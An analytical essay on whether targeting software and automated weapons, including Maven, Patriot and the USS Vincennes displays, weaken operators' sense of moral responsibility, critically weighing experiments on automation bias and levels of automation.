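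So civilians may be a poor guide to how soldiers experience such decisions. The finding on disobedience also suggests that, if rejecting a target feels like disobeying, a soldier may feel less ownership of that decision than a civilian would. This matters for designers, who tend to think of the reject button as the place where an operator exercises his own judgement. However, these cadets had no machine to disobey, and soldiers may not regard overruling software as disobedience.

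### Changing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily an AI can persuade people for or against a simulated strike. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

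After the participant answered, a robot gave an opinion that agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. They reversed their decision on whether to fire about as often. In those cases their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

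Holbrook and colleagues' results are mainly evidence of automation bias, and the researchers did not measure responsibility. People who considered the robot more intelligent followed it more, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and because nobody told them whether their answers were correct, they had little chance of discovering that its advice was worthless. It is sensible for an unsure person to follow a partner they believe has a better memory, so the participants' mistake was mostly that they overestimated the robot.

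In the laboratory, people who adopted the robot's answer were on average no more confident in it than they had been in their own, at 48 out of 100 compared with 49. This could point to something more like a moral buffer, since Anna, who approved a target despite her doubts, would have answered the same way. But people who had to guess, and used the robot's answer to choose, would also have answered this way.

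The participants also seem to have kept the victims in mind. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. This reluctance should have disappeared if the robot had made them indifferent to the consequences.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their identification in 68 percent of cases when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed and in 65 percent when a machine disagreed through a text box. This suggests that seeing the machine as a kind of person wasn't why people followed its advice. The test was weak, though, because participants rated the humanoid as only slightly more humanlike than the machine with the text box.

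In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser in command exercises for three months. For 41 cadets the adviser was a robot, and for the other 21 it was a human doing the same job. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the cadets with a robot and ten of those with a human changed their answer, nearly half of each group. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 changed their answer again.

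Cummings feared that a computer could acquire authority by being right repeatedly. But in Tossell and colleagues' study of cadets, the robot had about as much influence after three months as a person in the same role. The study did not ask any cadets to reconsider without advice, so some may have changed their answer because someone asked them again. Wolff's dissertation on moral advice also found that AI and human advisers had comparable influence. Advice to choose the greater good had little effect on answers to sacrificial dilemmas in that research, so the content of the advice may matter more than who gives it.

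Neither study reports how responsible people felt, so they may have followed both kinds of adviser equally often without feeling equally responsible.

### From the laboratory to war

Nobody died in these experiments. Participants missed a gauge, crashed a drone in a video or fired a simulated missile, and the cadets who chose between soldiers and civilians did so in a questionnaire. The ratings of responsibility are therefore particularly hard to interpret. A cadet who rates his responsibility for a simulated strike at 69 out of 100 may be describing how responsible a drone pilot ought to feel, rather than how responsible he feels.

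Real victims could change the result in either direction. Operators who know that people will die may check more carefully and feel more responsible, whatever the software recommends. But they also have a much stronger motive to distance themselves from what they do. Participants in a simulation have no real deaths to feel guilty about, so laboratory studies may underestimate how readily people would use a moral buffer.

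Evidence of automation bias is somewhat easier to extend to war, because people can misread a screen or believe a wrong label without any desire to avoid guilt. The sizes of the effects are harder to extend. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, and a military would presumably stop using a tool that inaccurate if it noticed. The aid in Skitka's experiment was right far more often, so it is probably a better model of a useful targeting tool. People have good reason to rely on such a tool, and they may stop looking for errors because errors are rare. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise in more realistic conditions.

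The experiments also left out most of the organisation around an operator. He may have already approved hundreds of targets, with a lawyer at the next desk and a commander who wants the list finished by evening. Any of these could affect how responsible he feels as much as the software does. Results from students may also not hold for professionals. When Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots, a demand for accountability that worked on students made no significant difference.

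## Display features blamed for distancing operators

A designer can change a symbol, a help screen or a status message without changing the rest of an interface, so it helps to know which features could create a moral buffer. Cummings suspects that map symbols, a game-like look and cheerful graphics might make an operator grasp less of the harm. She also suspects that operators might feel less responsible for the harm when a system does a lot and explains little.

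### Symbols in place of people

An operator who works from a map sees marks, most of them generated by software. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, divides sensors into two classes. Some, such as video cameras, extend human sight by showing the operator what he would see if he stood where the camera is. Others, such as radars, measure reflections, from which an algorithm infers that an object exists and where it is going. The display then draws a symbol for the inferred object. A camera with the right software can do both, as when a digital camera draws a box around a face.

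Besides the missing cues, Cummings takes from Milgram a second explanation for why people more readily harm someone they can't see. In this "narrowing of the cognitive field", people stop thinking about the victim at all. The two explanations call for different remedies. A label showing that nine people are in a building could remind an operator who had stopped thinking about them, but it would do little for one who already knew the number and felt nothing.

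The evidence that showing people as symbols distances operators is indirect. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when they heard the learner pounding on the wall, and high-definition video absorbed Lee's drone crews, but neither finding compares a symbol with a picture of the same people. Viewers can also miss what a video shows. A Carnegie Endowment transcript gives the example of five people who watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot.

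Often no picture is available to show the operator instead of a symbol. Hew notes that radar reaches further than cameras, so without a symbol for a distant aircraft, the operator may see nothing. A symbol can also convey more about people than a picture does. A school seen from above is a flat roof, and a symbol labelled "school" gives the operator more information about who is probably inside.

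### Screens that look like games

Grossman called killing through screens "Nintendo warfare". Cummings adds that the interfaces of smart weapons resemble popular video games. She thinks they give operators a greater sense of detachment than ever before in modern warfare.

She doesn't say which resemblance to a game matters. The graphics might look like a game's, the operator might use the same kind of controller, or the work might have a game's rhythm, in which a target appears, the player hits it and another appears. The controller may just be a comfortable way to steer a camera. The rhythm seems the most worrying resemblance because it gives an operator a reason to want the next target.

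The supposed mechanism is that people bring habits from games, where nobody dies, to a similar screen that controls a real weapon. Cummings reports no test of this, and her comparison with earlier wars can't isolate the screen's effect, because a weapon with a game-like screen is usually also a long-range weapon whose operator is safe. If he kills more readily than an infantryman, the reason could be the screen's appearance, the distance or his safety.

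Lee's interviews also count somewhat against the idea that game-like displays distance operators. A Reaper crew watches moving video on a screen and fires from a safe distance, much as in a video game, yet the crews became more involved with the people they watched. Perhaps a game-like screen distances operators only when it shows them little about their targets. If so, the missing information causes the distancing, and the resemblance to a game adds nothing. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same video and the same targets, but adding game-like graphics and sounds for only one group.

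### The cartoon dog

Cummings's most specific example is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a "happy, cute, and nonaggressive dog". She found the dog a curious choice for a planner who has millions of dollars in weapons at his disposal and schedules ships, planes and troops.

She argues that the dog could help create a moral buffer, because the planner would be "planning certain death through such an innocuous medium" and might feel more detached from it. She accepts that a help feature is useful and objects only to how this one looked.

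Cummings also considers the defence that planners are already under a lot of stress, and that a cheerful screen with the dog at least doesn't add to it. She replies that making the task seem more fun and less distasteful is the wrong way to reduce stress.

Whether Cummings is right depends on why the planner is stressed. If he can't find the menu for entering a route, a friendly helper like the dog may calm him down without changing how he sees the strike. If he is troubled because the strike will probably kill a family, his distress is appropriate, and a designer shouldn't try to relieve it. In her reply, she assumes that the dog makes the planning itself seem fun, but it might only make asking for help less tedious.

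Cummings reports no test of the dog's effect. A test could give two groups of planners the same strike to plan and the same help, with the dog for one group and a plain question mark for the other. If the planners with the dog were calmer but checked just as often for civilians near the target, and felt just as responsible, the result would support the defence of the dog. The test should last for weeks, because people soon stop noticing a cartoon they see every day.

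The dog is also an odd illustration of her advice. She tells designers to be careful with such elements in interfaces that require very quick decisions, but mission planning is the slow part of the work. It took months with the older missiles she describes. A planner has time to think about what he is doing, whether or not the interface includes a dog.

Part of her objection may be that planning deaths with a cartoon on the screen is disrespectful. Many people would agree, just as they would object to a surgeon telling jokes over a dying patient. That disrespect is a good enough reason to remove the dog even if the dog has no effect on planners, but it isn't evidence of a moral buffer.

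### Low observability

A system has low observability when it acts on its own authority and gives its operator little feedback. Cummings takes the term from research on cockpits by Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1994). They found that pilots may come to see such automation as an independent agent capable of wilful action, a perception they called "perceived animacy". Pilots asked "What is it doing?" as well as why it had done something.

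When a missile on an operator's map turns towards a different target without his command, and the screen doesn't show why, it is natural for him to think that the missile, or the computer, wanted to turn. If he then regards the strike as the computer's act, the display has helped to create a moral buffer. A message such as "low on fuel, diverted to nearest target" would have let him trace the turn to a rule that somebody wrote.

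Pilots' questions about what the automation is doing support only the first half of this explanation, since a pilot may ask them because he feels very responsible for his passengers. People may also fail to notice what the automation is doing, as the crew of Asiana Flight 214 did with their throttle, and they can hardly blame a machine for a change they don't know about. There is still a strong case for better feedback, because an operator who knows why the missile turned is better able to correct it, however responsible he feels.

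### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the Navy's most modern, and its crew was highly trained. Cummings writes that the investigation found no fault in the software or hardware and blamed an inadequate and overly complex display.

Her account focuses on altitude. The airliner was climbing away from the ship, but the crew thought it was descending towards them. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so during combat controllers had to compare readings from different times and work out the rate in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator.

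Hew relies on the official investigation and on an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, who listed 15 problems that led to the shootdown. One concerned the equipment that identifies aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. The airliner left Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport, at 10:17 local time, and transmitted a code that civilian aircraft generally used. At 10:20 the equipment reported a code that Iranian military aircraft regularly used. It was probably still sending signals to aircraft near the airport and had picked up a reply from one of them, though this was never officially confirmed. The display showed the military code next to the airliner's symbol, and the crew classified the airliner as military.

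Another problem was that the airliner's track number changed. The Vincennes had labelled it 4474, while a frigate sailing with the Vincennes used 4131. When the two ships' tracks were merged, the airliner kept the frigate's number. At 10:22, with the airliner less than 20 nautical miles away, the captain asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By then 4474 belonged to another aircraft, which was descending and gaining speed over the Gulf of Oman. At least one crew member seems to have typed in the number and read that aircraft's data off the screen.

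This complicates the remedy that Cummings's account implies. If the display had shown the rate of altitude change beside the airliner's own symbol, the crew could have seen that it was climbing. But if someone looked up 4474, the same feature would have given them faster and more convincing evidence for the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending.

With a better display, the crew would have known about the passengers and grasped more of the harm. But ignorance alone doesn't amount to distancing. If it did, every misidentified target would involve a moral buffer, and the term would add nothing to "mistake".

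The crew also believed that they were under attack and might die within minutes, so they were not calmly watching a remote place. Correct information would have given them a strong reason to hold fire, however little they felt for the people on board. They would probably still have fired if they had had a vivid picture of a fighter pilot but the same wrong information.

Bad information therefore explains the Vincennes shootdown better than a moral buffer does. Cummings writes that usability was not the core problem and that the "much deeper" issues include responsibility and accountability. That's true of the designers, who had a moral duty to show a crew what it needed to know. But she offers no evidence that anyone on the ship felt less responsible because of the display, or went along with the identification despite doubting it, so the shootdown supports the case for better displays but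 is a poor example of a moral buffer.

### Hew's argument about meaning and truth

Hew, an analyst at the Australian defence department's research organisation, draws a different moral conclusion from the Vincennes case. He argues that a display can undermine a commander's moral agency, by which he means the commander's status as someone who deserves praise or blame for his actions.

He starts from Searle's thought experiment and puts a commander in the place of the man with the rule book. The symbols on the display replace the Chinese characters, and the control panel replaces the slot through which the man returns his answers. The commander might follow a rule such as "if this mark moves inside the circle, set the flag to true". He could apply it perfectly without considering that the mark is an aircraft with people in it. From this Hew derives two conditions:

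- *Meaning.* A commander must think about what the symbols stand for. If the system causes him to handle them purely as symbols, his moral agency is undermined.
- *Truth.* He must be able to find out whether the symbols are true. This includes checking that a sensor works and that he is using it in conditions, such as weather, for which someone has tested it.

Hew compares these with Aristotle's view that people are not to blame for what they do under compulsion or through ignorance. The man with the rule book contributes nothing to the rules, so the explanation for his answers lies outside him. Ignorance excuses a commander only if he could not have avoided it. A commander who could have checked the sensor but chose not to is accountable for not knowing.

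Both conditions are necessary, but Hew does not claim they are sufficient. He also admits that when a commander loses moral agency, there is no established procedure for dividing responsibility among those who designed, built and authorised the system.

He first suspected that the Vincennes's command centre had made its crew handle information as mere symbols, but he found this extremely difficult to diagnose without knowing what was going on in their minds. He settled on the narrower claim that information lost its meaning as it passed between people and machines. The captain presumably meant "What is the approaching aircraft doing?", but he compressed this into a number, and whoever typed the number in did not turn it back into the question.

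This describes the error very well, but it doesn't establish that the captain lacked moral agency. He understood that the mark was an aircraft and that a missile would destroy it, but he was wrong about which aircraft it was. That is ordinary ignorance, and we don't need to compare him to a man in a sealed room to ask whether he could have avoided it.

The condition about meaning is also too strict for habit. Hew thinks his conclusion holds even more strongly if a commander applies the rules out of habit. But someone who drives home without thinking and hits a cyclist is still to blame, because he could have paid attention. Habit excuses a commander only if the system left the commander unable to stop and think, so one who drifted into routine with time to spare doesn't have this excuse.

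The condition about truth is more useful to designers because they can build something to meet it, such as a way to see which aircraft an identification signal came from. It also applies to operators who feel fully responsible, because Hew asks whether a commander is in fact responsible, while Cummings mainly asks whether he feels responsible.

### What a Maven user sees and clicks

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a much newer display than those Cummings wrote about. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it using public demonstrations, Palantir documents, and reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. The main screen is a map that combines data from many sources, 179 of them in the version that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used in 2024. Software searches satellite and drone video for objects and puts a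 yellow box around each one it identifies as a potential target. The map reportedly outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue.

Cameron Stanley's demonstration in March 2026 gives the best public view of the clicks. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* contains an unofficial transcript and a summary of what appeared on the screen. Together with CSIS's account, it suggests roughly this sequence:

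1. The user finds a detection on the map. In the demonstration, according to Awesome Capital (2026), Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot.
2. The user clicks left, right and left again, and the detection moves into a targeting workflow.
3. It appears on a board with columns, which Flecto lists as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". Stanley says each column involves a different type of decision.
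4. The software ranks the units that could strike the target by criteria such as time, distance, fuel and munitions. Flecto's summary gives the top match as "STRYKER1", with a time to target of 4 minutes and 23 seconds.
5. The user selects a unit and orders the strike.
6. The user watches the result through drone or satellite feeds and records the damage. The demonstration ended, in Flecto's summary, with the target more than 95 percent destroyed and no collateral damage.

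The three clicks that made the demonstration famous therefore nominate a target rather than approve a strike. Stanley refers to a decision made after nomination and before the choice of a weapon, but he doesn't explain who makes it or what that person sees. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an earlier version developed with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which the software passes a request up the chain of command for approval. The public demonstration shows less of this approval step than of any other, although it is the step that matters most for a moral buffer.

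### How Maven compares

Maven doesn't always replace people with symbols. When it draws a yellow box on drone video, the picture stays visible inside the box, so an analyst can look at it and disagree with the label. On the board, the target is one entry among others. Probasco reports that the software can change the interface according to a user's role and clearance. An analyst might therefore see people walking past a car while the officer who approves the strike sees only an entry in a column, though the officer could presumably ask for the video. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the military's AI tools let amateurs build their own applications, so the screen may also differ between units.

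The board looks more like office software than a game. Companies use similar boards to track orders and repairs. Cummings worried that a cheerful interface could make killing seem fun, but a board like this could make it seem like paperwork, which may be more effective at stopping people from thinking about it. Stanley's language also sounds like office work. He speaks of a "detection" that enters a "workflow", and of "actioning" a target. Military slang alone shouldn't count as a moral buffer, but words on the screen are part of the interface, and a designer could replace them. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different words would change what users feel or decide.

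These accounts include only a loose equivalent of the cartoon dog, a set of assistants based on large language models that users can question in ordinary language. CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features that were still planned, in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. An assistant that can explain its proposal gives more feedback than a ranking with no explanation, which should make the software less mysterious. But because it converses in ordinary language, people may find it easier to treat it as a colleague who shares the decision.

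In the demonstrated sequence, Maven doesn't have low observability in Sarter and Woods's sense, since a person has to click before a target moves forward. The ranking of weapons is also fairly transparent, because a user can compare the options by time, distance and fuel. The public accounts give less detail on what a user learns about why the software put a box around a particular car. Good feedback would matter more in the automated arrangement that Palantir described to Rozouvan, where nobody has to make any further decisions after approving the target.

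Maven does fairly well on Hew's condition about truth, at least when users have time. They can move between drone video, radar and other sources without leaving the map, to check one against another. In the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Hew wants this sort of check, though few units at war will have the developers nearby. But GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding".

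Combining sources also risks repeating the error that misled the crew of the Vincennes, when a true signal from one aircraft appeared beside the symbol of another. With 179 sources, Maven has many more chances to attach correct information to the wrong object. For instance, if a phone's location is accurate only to within a few car lengths, the software might assign the phone to the wrong car in a parking lot. A user who saw the video, the phone's location and the label together could mistake them for three pieces of evidence about the same car.

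It is unclear whether Maven distances its users more than earlier tools did. Stanley showed a picture of an operations centre from an earlier exercise, full of whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. An officer who approved a target from a slide probably saw less of the people near it than a Maven user with live video does. But he may have had to ask a colleague what the slide meant, and Maven could remove that conversation.

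## Levels of automation and management by exception

One operator may have to order a strike before anything happens, while another, looking at the same map, only has to stop a strike that the software is about to carry out. Cummings suspected that higher levels of automation contribute to a moral buffer. Operators may feel less responsible for the result when the software does more of the work.

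### What the operator still does at levels 3 to 7

On the ten-level scale of automation, levels 3 to 7 matter most for weapons. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is approaching an air-defence battery.

| Level | What the software does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lists a few responses, such as firing, sending a radio warning or waiting | Chooses one | No launch |
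| 4 | Recommends firing | Accepts or rejects the advice, and gives any order himself | No launch |
| 5 | Recommends firing and prepares the launch | Agrees or refuses | No launch |
| 6 | Announces that it will fire in ten seconds | Objects or fails to object | The battery fires |
| 7 | Fires, then reports it | Hears about it | The battery has already fired |

At level 3 the operator makes a real choice, though only among the options on the list. If the software leaves out the radio warning, he may never think of it. At level 4 he has to come up with any alternatives himself, but he still gives the order. At level 5 he only says yes or no, but the launch can't happen without his approval, so he can't easily tell himself he had nothing to do with it.

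At level 6 he can contribute to a launch by sitting still. At level 7 he contributes nothing once the engagement has begun.

A Patriot battery fires by itself only if a person has first put it in automatic mode, a deliberate act with foreseeable results. If the same person then watches a launch, he may well think of the launch as his own act. But the operator watching may have chosen the mode hours earlier, when the screen was empty, or taken over the console from someone who had already chosen it.

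### Why a veto may weaken felt responsibility

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. If operators judge themselves the same way, one who lets a launch go ahead will feel less responsible than one who orders it, even if both knew the same facts and could have prevented the same deaths.

Silence is also ambiguous, because an operator who doesn't veto may have agreed, hesitated or looked away, and the system treats all three as consent. Clicking "approve" at least shows that he was willing to say he agreed. Without that step, he may not know afterwards whether he decided to fire. The veto procedure therefore adds the kind of ambiguity that Cummings associates with a moral buffer.

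Operators may also take a default as advice. If their superiors have set a system to fire unless someone objects, operators can reasonably infer that most launches should go ahead and that they would have to explain a veto rather than a launch.

How an operator feels about failing to veto a bad launch depends largely on what he thinks his job is. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown takes no comfort in having done nothing, because his job was to act. Similarly, an operator whose only task is to stop bad launches may feel as bad about a missed veto as about a wrong order. He is more likely to feel less bad about the missed veto if he sees himself as minding a machine that does the work. The delivery drone experiment, in which people felt less responsible when they had only one action available, can't settle this because the researchers did not vary the default.

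### An approval can be just as empty

Anna, who doubted her target but regarded approving it as a formality, was working at level 5. An operator who approves a hundred targets in a row may be no more aware of making decisions than one who watches a hundred countdowns, and accounts of approvals in Gaza that took only seconds suggest that this can happen. An operator who has half an hour to veto a strike, and who studies the evidence, calls a colleague and lets the strike go ahead only when he is satisfied, contributes more than one who clicks "approve" after two seconds.

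In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the Patriot as a US Army psychologist. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody has ever clearly defined the term. Developers and users assume they meet the requirement even when they have little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

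The nominal level therefore isn't enough to establish how much an operator contributes. One would also need to know how long he has to decide, whether he can check the computer against another source, and how often he refuses. The level does determine what happens when he runs out of time.

### Five tracks in ten seconds

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to veto each launch, and five tracks (objects the radar is following) appear at once. Four are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft. All five countdowns run at the same time, so he has an average of two seconds for each track. If he needs four seconds to check a track properly, he can check only two before time runs out.

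Assume he picks those two at random and judges them correctly. The table compares this with what happens if the system needs his approval within the same ten seconds.

| Procedure | Chance of firing at the aircraft | Missiles engaged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Exception: he checks two tracks and vetoes the aircraft if he finds it | 60% | 4 of 4 |
| Consent: he checks two tracks and approves only missiles | 0% | 1.6 of 4 |
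| Consent: he approves all five tracks without checking | 100% | 4 of 4 |

Under management by exception, three of the five tracks go unchecked, so the aircraft has a three in five chance of being one of them. Under careful consent the aircraft is safe, but an average of 2.4 missiles get through without anyone firing at them. The operator knows those missiles could kill the people around him, so he has a strong reason to click "approve" five times. If he does, he is more dangerous to the aircraft than an operator who could only veto, although he nominally has more control.

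With a 15-second window, the operator can check three tracks, and the risk to the aircraft under management by exception falls to 40 percent. If the window stays at ten seconds but the tracks arrive two seconds apart, he can check four before their countdowns end, and the risk falls to 20 percent.

When all five tracks arrive at once, the operator never looks at three of the targets the battery engages. He would be largely right to feel that he did not decide to fire at them, so this feeling alone would not indicate a moral buffer.

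### The British Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first Patriot shootdown of the 2003 Iraq war. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), the same kind of radio equipment the Vincennes had, but got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

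Several things had gone wrong before the battery's crew saw the symbol. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, so they also fitted a descending Tornado that didn't answer IFF signals. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

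The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working largely without its headquarters. The term does not refer to whether the battery could fire without a person.

The inquiry's summary describes a human decision to fire, though it does not state the engagement mode. It says the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage" and launched the missile. It adds that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

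Cummings and colleagues, by contrast, link the Patriot's friendly fire incidents to its automatic mode. Hawley also traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on that mode, and he writes that the system could "remain" in it after the first one, which suggests that batteries had already been using it. This may be compatible with the British account, which leaves little doubt that people chose to fire. Hawley mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so the battery may have been automatic against those but still have needed a person to fire at an anti-radiation missile, though this is a guess.

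### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the American inquiry's finding that these reports made people at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they had all detected the same missile. There was no missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the false track to the Patriot's ghosting problem, which arose here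 because nearby radars were following the same aircraft. The second report was therefore much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found White's aircraft instead, and the interceptor killed him.

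News reports differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the inquiry's summary, which says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were then launched. The quotation fits Hawley's account better. If he is right, a person's order triggered the launch, but nobody ordered the battery to fire.

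The standby rule was an attempt to restore human consent. Returning a launcher to ready worked much like an approval at level 5, except that the man who gave the order did not know he was approving anything, so he could hardly have felt at that moment that he was responsible for firing. He could have been unaware of what the order would do even if he cared deeply about the consequences of firing.

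Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after the launch. White's father said that the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after White saw them launch, so the director would have had very little time to abort. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and thinks the board judged with hindsight. The US military eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

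### Checking Cummings's explanation

Cummings blames the confusing and incorrect displays, the ten-second veto, and a lack of training, which she says the operators admitted. The inquiries support some of this.

The Tornado's attackers saw a clear symbol for the wrong object, so their display was certainly incorrect, but "confusing" describes it poorly. Other operators were confused. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television journalist with a Patriot battery, who described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. *Machine Failing* places much of the blame on how Raytheon, the manufacturer, developed the software, with users giving feedback only near the end. It also cites a Defense Science Board task force that found the Patriot's IFF had performed poorly, a problem that had already appeared in training exercises.

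The criticism of training has better support. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms and threats specific to Iraq. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews.

It is misleading to blame the deaths in these two shootdowns mainly on operators failing to use a ten-second veto in time. The operators who shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and they seem to have decided to fire rather than failed to stop a launch. In the F/A-18 case, the crucial mistake was the order that made the launcher ready. A limit of ten or 15 seconds may still be right for the automatic mode in general.

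### Moral buffer, automation bias or neither

Automation bias explains part of what happened. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". Cummings and colleagues quote an Army report that soldiers were "100% reliant" on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the Patriot as a case of bias in organisational policies and procedures. That seems right, because the crew that fired on the Tornado did not come to trust the system on their own.

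The crew did check the IFF, though, and the lack of a reply agreed with the symbol. A less trusting crew might have waited or asked the neighbouring battery. But American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. In the F/A-18 case, automation bias may have led people to accept a false track that two batteries had reported, but the launch itself came from a misunderstanding about the mode.

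There is no evidence of a moral buffer in either case. The published findings do not cover how responsible the crews felt. More importantly, the crews thought they were firing at unmanned missiles, so they had no reason to distance themselves from a killing. A moral buffer could have played a part if someone had suspected that the target was an aircraft and used the computer's label to put the suspicion aside, but the inquiries do not mention this.

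### Accepting a higher workload

Cummings argues that designers should sometimes choose a lower level of automation even if it gives operators more work. The extra work keeps operators mentally engaged and aware of the situation, so they can better handle the critical parts of a task. In her view, a decision support system should improve decisions, and speed matters less.

In 2004 an Army general asked how Patriot crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew that has spent the day classifying some tracks by hand should be better prepared for that minute than one that has only watched a screen.

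Giving operators more work helps only if they have attention to spare, and an attack can use that up within seconds. In their Tomahawk research, Cummings and colleagues report that performance fell when people had to control 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12.

One response is adaptive automation, in which the software takes over more of the work when the operator is busy. Cummings and colleagues give the example of a bombing mission with several drones. The operator has little to do while the drones cruise and much more during the approach and the bombing, so the level of automation could rise for those phases. They object that this would probably handle unexpected situations badly and would ignore differences between operators. It also seems bad for responsibility, since the operator would do a smaller share of the work during the bombing than during the cruise.

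*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a thesis that Cummings supervised, describes an earlier experiment in which people controlled several unmanned vehicles with an automated planner. They could accept, reject or try to modify its plans. Frequent replanning increased their workload and worsened the results. The researchers called the people who worked well with the planner "Consenters". They performed better than the others and had a lower workload. Despite the name, the experiment did not compare management by consent with management by exception. The label described how people behaved, so the Consenters may simply have been better at the task.

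In Clare's own experiment, 30 people used simulated vehicles to find, track and destroy targets. The software could not launch a weapon without their approval. In one version, participants could give the planner only one objective at a time. They did better at individual goals such as finding new targets, but they also sometimes broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission. Participants must have approved those strikes, so requiring their approval did not ensure that they followed the rules.

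Neither experiment shows whether a veto weakens an operator's sense of responsibility. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same vehicles, advice and time, and change only what happens if the operator does nothing. They would then ask the operators who had made each decision, including those where the operator did nothing.

### When approval comes too late

Missile defence is the strongest case for management by exception. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and fast for a person to take part directly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also calls automation compelling for this work, and cites Raytheon's description of the Patriot as automated with a human override. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Patriot,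 the Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, have been in service for decades and can engage targets without a human under defined conditions.

A strict approval rule can keep a weapon from being used when it is needed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley writes that getting approval was often impractical against ballistic missiles and that the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm in this case because no more missiles arrived.

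The protection lost to an approval rule also depends on how many missiles the defence would otherwise stop, and official figures on this have been unreliable. NBC News reports that American officials credited the Patriot with stopping at least 10 of the 17 missiles fired at Kuwait in 2003. After the 1991 war, the military and Raytheon had claimed a success rate of up to 80 percent, but congressional auditors later found that the Patriot had intercepted no more than 4 of 47 Iraqi Scuds.

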